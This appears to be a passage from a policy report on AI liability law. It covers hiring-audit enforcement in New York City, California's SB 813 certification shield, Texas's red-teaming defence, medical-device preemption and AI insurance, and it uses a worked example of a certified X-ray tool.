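These figures don't prove that the other employers broke the law. Some may not have used such a tool. Others may have decided that their tool didn't influence decisions enough for the law to apply, a judgment the law largely left to them. Outsiders can't tell whether a company is exempt or ignoring the law, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". Nearly all the audits they found reported ratios above 0.8. That could mean the tools were fair, or that employers with worse results had found reasons not to publish.

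The New York State Comptroller's *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025) examined how New York City's consumer and worker protection department enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The department had received only two complaints about hiring tools. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls about such tools to the city's helpline, 75% did not reach the right place. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

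Waiting for complaints was a poor plan, because rejected applicants rarely know that software was involved. The law largely failed to get audits done and published. It may still have reduced discrimination, for instance if vendors corrected their tools before an audit, but neither study measured that.

Illinois has avoided some of these problems. Its law covers companies based on their revenue and computing power, so they have less room to argue that it doesn't apply to them, although outsiders can't easily check computing power. Large frontier developers must register from January 2027 and pay fees that will fund the law's administration. The state will publish a list of those that have registered, and a missing name should be easy to notice when only a handful of companies qualify.

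Colorado's new law looks more like New York City's. A company has to judge for itself whether its tool "materially influences" a decision, unless the attorney general writes rules that narrow the choice. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 to help enforce the law in its first budget year, assuming the work would take less than half of one employee's time.

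## Should testing or an audit protect a company from liability?

A thorough test or audit should count in a company's favour, but there is little reason yet to let one defeat an injured person's claim. AI auditors differ too much in skill and independence, and no certificate covers what a company does after the audit. California lawmakers considered strong protection for certified developers in 2025 but dropped it before the bill became law. Texas has a defence for companies that discover their own violations, but it applies only when the state sues.

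### One claim under four rules

Suppose an approved auditor certified version 4 of the X-ray tool in March, before its release. The patient whose pneumonia the tool missed on May 6 sues the developer for negligence. Her best evidence is the report of three missed cases that the developer received on April 10 and kept from its other customers until May 15.

| Form of protection | What the developer has to show | What the patient has to prove | Probable result |
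|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence for the jury | That the audit is relevant to her claim | That the developer was careless and this injured her | She could win, because the audit came before the April report |
| Rebuttable presumption of reasonable care | That the tool had a valid certificate | The same, starting with evidence that contradicts the presumption | She could win by using the April report |
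| Defence for faults found and cured | That it found the fault itself and corrected it in time | The same, if the defence fails | She could win, because the correction came in June |
| Immunity | That the tool had a valid certificate on May 6 | That the developer's misconduct was intentional | She loses |

The presumption adds little in an ordinary negligence case, because the patient already has to prove carelessness and can overcome the presumption with some contrary evidence. It would matter more if the legislature also required unusually strong proof, or if a court would otherwise have inferred carelessness from the malfunction itself.

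The outcome under the third defence depends heavily on its wording. The developer's own tests had found the weakness on portable scanners before release. If finding a fault were enough, the developer would win even though it then sold the tool knowing of the danger.

### How California's SB 813 lost its shield

According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), Senator Jerry McNerney replaced the bill's contents in March 2025 with a plan for private certifiers, called multistakeholder regulatory organizations (MROs), which the attorney general would approve for three years at a time. His office said that certified developers would be eligible for "certain legal protections".

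Those protections came close to immunity. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025), explains that a certificate in force at the time of an injury would have been a complete defence unless the misconduct was intentional. The law firm Pillsbury called this a "certification shield".

The liability shield covered deployers as well as developers. In the committee's example, a company notices serious safety problems in a certified self-driving system but puts the cars on the road anyway, and one kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could recover nothing from the company or the developer. Deployers would also have had a reason to avoid looking for dangers, so that nobody could accuse them of causing harm intentionally.

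The committee also doubted that the certifiers (MROs) would be independent. Each MRO would have audited its own independence, and the attorney general could not have changed an MRO's plan. Fathom, which sponsored the bill, estimated that only a handful of organisations were qualified to become MROs and named itself among them.

In response, McNerney agreed to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption that protected only developers. The May 1, 2025 version let an injured person overcome the presumption with "admissible evidence the court finds contrary to the presumption" (California Senate Appropriations Committee, *SB 813 (McNerney)*, 2025). The committee's staff warned that the change could lead to more complex lawsuits, costing the state about $10,500 for each day in court. The committee held the bill on May 23, which stopped its progress for the year (Plural Policy, 2025).

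The presumption was gone by the bill's January 5, 2026 version, which renamed the certifiers independent verification organizations (IVOs) and had a new state commission designate them. The legislature's analyses don't explain why the presumption was removed. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *California AI Standards and Safety Commission* (2026) repeats the warning about court costs, although the bill no longer contained a presumption.

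Those costs and opposition from injured people's lawyers are plausible reasons for the removal. But the Consumer Attorneys of California remained on the list of opponents, and the technology trade group TechNet now complained that the bill "lacks clear incentives".

A July amendment added a much weaker provision, making an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission* (2026). Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill with that phrase in it on September 9.

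The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), drops the commission and gives the work to the state's Government Operations Agency. By January 1, 2028, the agency must decide how auditors can apply to become IVOs, what expertise and independence they need, and when to suspend them. It must also convene working groups of AI safety experts, engineers from competing AI companies, and others to work on standards. Companies don't have to hire an IVO. If one does, the IVO may charge it a market rate, but the fee can't depend on the result of the assessment.

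The act's sentence about lawsuits changes little, because a jury could already hear about a relevant audit. It covers only audits that follow a standard identified under the act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. It may mainly stop a company from arguing that passing an audit is enough to prove it took reasonable care.

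IVOs have also been proposed outside California. TechNet pointed to a proposal in Ohio, and the federal draft by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan would require large frontier developers to hire a licensed IVO twice a year. According to the Assembly committee, the federal draft would make verification mandatory, whereas McNerney's first plan made it a way to earn protection from liability.

### What the Texas defence covers

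Texas's AI law has been in force since January 1, 2026. Under the Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), a defendant "may not be found liable" if it discovers a violation through:

- feedback from a developer, a deployer or anyone else who believes there has been a violation
- testing, including red-teaming
- following guidelines set by state agencies
- an internal review, if the defendant substantially complies with NIST's risk-management profile for generative AI or another recognised framework

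Following NIST's guidance is no defence by itself. It matters only when a company finds a violation through internal review. A company that finds one by red-teaming doesn't need to follow any framework to claim a defence.

This part of the act doesn't require the company to fix what it finds, or to find it before the attorney general does. A separate provision gives companies 60 days to correct a violation after the attorney general notifies them, and those that do so and complete the required paperwork avoid a lawsuit. But read literally, the defence would protect even a company that red-teamed its system, found a violation and didn't fix it, although a court might well refuse to read it that way.

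The defence also suits the act's prohibitions poorly, because most of them concern intentional conduct, such as deploying a system to encourage suicide or to discriminate unlawfully. Even if red-teaming reveals that a chatbot encourages suicide, it is unlikely to show that the developer intended this.

The act separately presumes that a person used "reasonable care as required under this chapter", even without any testing. No other provision in the chapter mentions reasonable care, so it is unclear what the presumption adds. Colorado's repealed law at least made developers meet specific requirements before a court would presume they had used reasonable care.

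Only the attorney general can sue under the Texas act, although state licensing agencies can add sanctions. Penalties range from $10,000 for a violation the company could have corrected to $200,000 for one it could not, with further daily fines if the violation continues. The patient's negligence claim falls outside the act, so the X-ray tool's developer couldn't use this defence against her.

### Would protection make developers more careful?

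Fathom shares the worry that courts judge AI too late and without expertise, so other companies may learn little from a verdict about what to do. Experts could keep standards up to date, and companies that met them would know their legal position.

Protection might also encourage companies to seek outside review, since an audit report can otherwise become evidence against the company that paid for it. Reason Foundation's *California’s Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* praised the predictability of voluntary certification but warned lawmakers against setting expectations too early about what rules should exist and who should certify companies.

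The Consumer Attorneys of California replied that a company can already tell a jury that it met a good standard. If the jury agrees that the company was careful, the company doesn't need a liability shield. A shield changes the result only when the jury would have disagreed with the certifier, so its value depends on whether the jury or the certifier is more often right.

The developer in the earlier example suspected a serious fault. It expected to pay victims $1.5 million if it didn't investigate, while investigating and fixing any fault would cost $3 million. Suppose that, without immunity, it also expects to lose $2 million in other cases that it deserves to win.

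- Not investigating: $1.5 million + $2 million = $3.5 million
- Investigating and fixing any fault, without immunity: $3 million + $2 million = $5 million
- Investigating and fixing any fault, with immunity: $3 million
- Buying a lenient certificate that brings immunity: $200,000

With immunity, a company's cheapest option is a certificate from a lenient auditor, which leaves victims to bear an expected $5 million of harm. An honest investigation costs the company less than not investigating, as supporters of immunity hope, but far more than the lenient certificate.

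The California Senate Judiciary Committee feared a "race to the bottom" in which certifiers would lower their standards to attract clients. The worst penalty the bill set for a bad certifier was losing its designation. The experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat supports the committee's fear, because auditors whom the factories chose and paid were far more likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard.

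Certificates can also go out of date. Under the 2025 bill, each MRO would state how long a certificate lasts and which updates require a new one. Those terms would help when the X-ray tool's developer releases version 5, but not when a hospital reports missed cases between audits. The patient's strongest complaint is about what the developer did in April, which an audit in March could not have examined. If a certificate barred her claim, the developer would also have less reason to keep monitoring.

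A narrower rule could meet some of the supporters' concerns. In 2025 Texas protected small businesses that follow a recognised cybersecurity framework from punitive damages after a data breach, but left them liable for compensation. A similar rule for AI would reduce the legal risk a company takes by learning about a problem, and victims could still get compensation if an auditor made a mistake.

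### The example of medical devices

Makers of some medical devices already have strong protection once the FDA has approved their product. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a balloon catheter burst while a doctor was opening a patient's artery. The Congressional Research Service's *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc* explains that the Supreme Court ruled 8 to 1 for the manufacturer, because the FDA's premarket approval, its strictest review, bars state-law claims that would impose requirements different from or additional to the federal ones. These include many claims of negligent design, testing or labelling.

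Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg dissented, arguing that Congress meant to override the states' own approval schemes, not injured people's lawsuits. But the rule has lasted. Winston & Strawn's *District Court Recognizes Loper Bright Does Not Undermine Basis for Express Preemption* describes a court that still applied it after the Supreme Court told judges in 2024 to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of statutes.

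The protection depends on how closely the FDA examined the device. Many devices reach the market through a lighter process called 510(k), in which the manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Supreme Court Limits Lawsuits Against Medical Device Manufacturers* notes that this process doesn't shield the manufacturer, because it creates no federal requirements specific to the device. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court put the average review at 1,200 hours for premarket approval and 20 hours for a 510(k). Most AI imaging tools have gone through 510(k), so the patient could probably sue the X-ray tool's developer.

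METR spent about 1,100 hours, assuming a 40-hour week, assessing how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. That is nearly as much time as the FDA spends on an average premarket approval, but METR was answering only one question about the company. METR also could not stop a release, whereas the FDA can refuse approval, forbid major changes and withdraw a device from sale.

A manufacturer that breaks the FDA's rules can still face some claims even if its device has premarket approval. Goodwin's *Medical Device Preemption After Riegel* (2009) notes that patients can bring claims that parallel the federal requirements. The March 2025 version of SB 813 would have given AI developers more protection, since a negligent developer would have kept its immunity as long as a private certifier left its certificate in place.

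The Sprint Fidelis, a wire that Medtronic made to connect implanted defibrillators to the heart, shows that a product can fail even after government approval. The FDA approved it in 2004 as a change to an earlier wire, without a new clinical trial. Some of the wires fractured, which could cause the defibrillator to give patients painful, needless shocks or stop it from delivering a shock they needed. Medtronic stopped selling the wire in 2007, after doctors had implanted it in more than 200,000 people.

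In 2009 a federal judge dismissed the patients' lawsuits because of *Riegel*. Medtronic later agreed to settle the claims for about $268 million, but the patients had to rely on its willingness to do so. AI developers update their products far more often than Medtronic changed its wires, so legal protection that carried over from one version to the next would be even riskier for AI.

The device rule gives manufacturers certainty. But it can't show whether protection from liability encourages companies to volunteer for scrutiny, because makers of the highest-risk devices need premarket approval anyway.

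### Pressure from insurers

Insurers can push companies towards testing and audits without any change in the law. Unlike a certifier, an insurer has to pay claims if a careless company passes its checks and then causes harm covered by the policy.

Some insurers have refused to cover AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional generative AI exclusions for general liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion, which applies to any use of AI, for some of its professional and management policies. A company whose policy contains such an exclusion has to buy separate cover or bear the risk itself.

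Specialist insurers often examine an AI system before insuring it. In 2025 Armilla launched a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that pays for certain losses when an AI tool performs worse than expected. For example, it could pay if a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% to 85%. Armilla assesses the model before offering cover. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company links its insurance to its own standard for AI agents, AIUC-1, which calls for yearly certification and new technical tests at least every three months. These are still specialist products, and there is no reliable count of how many AI policies require an outside audit.

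Cyber insurance suggests that requiring specific precautions as a condition of cover can spread among insurers. When losses from ransomware rose around 2020, many insurers began to require multi-factor authentication, in which users give a second proof of identity when they log in. In 2022 Travelers sued to cancel the policy of International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer, alleging that the company had misstated how widely it used this precaution. The company agreed to the cancellation. An AI developer that exaggerated its monitoring or red-teaming could likewise lose its cover when it needed to make a claim.

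Insurers have far fewer past claims for pricing AI risks than for established ones. An insurer that covers up to $10 million also has no financial reason to care whether an accident costs $20 million or $2 billion. Immunity for certified developers would remove much of insurers' remaining incentive to care about safety, because if injured people couldn't sue, insurers would have few claims to pay and little reason to check the quality of the certification.
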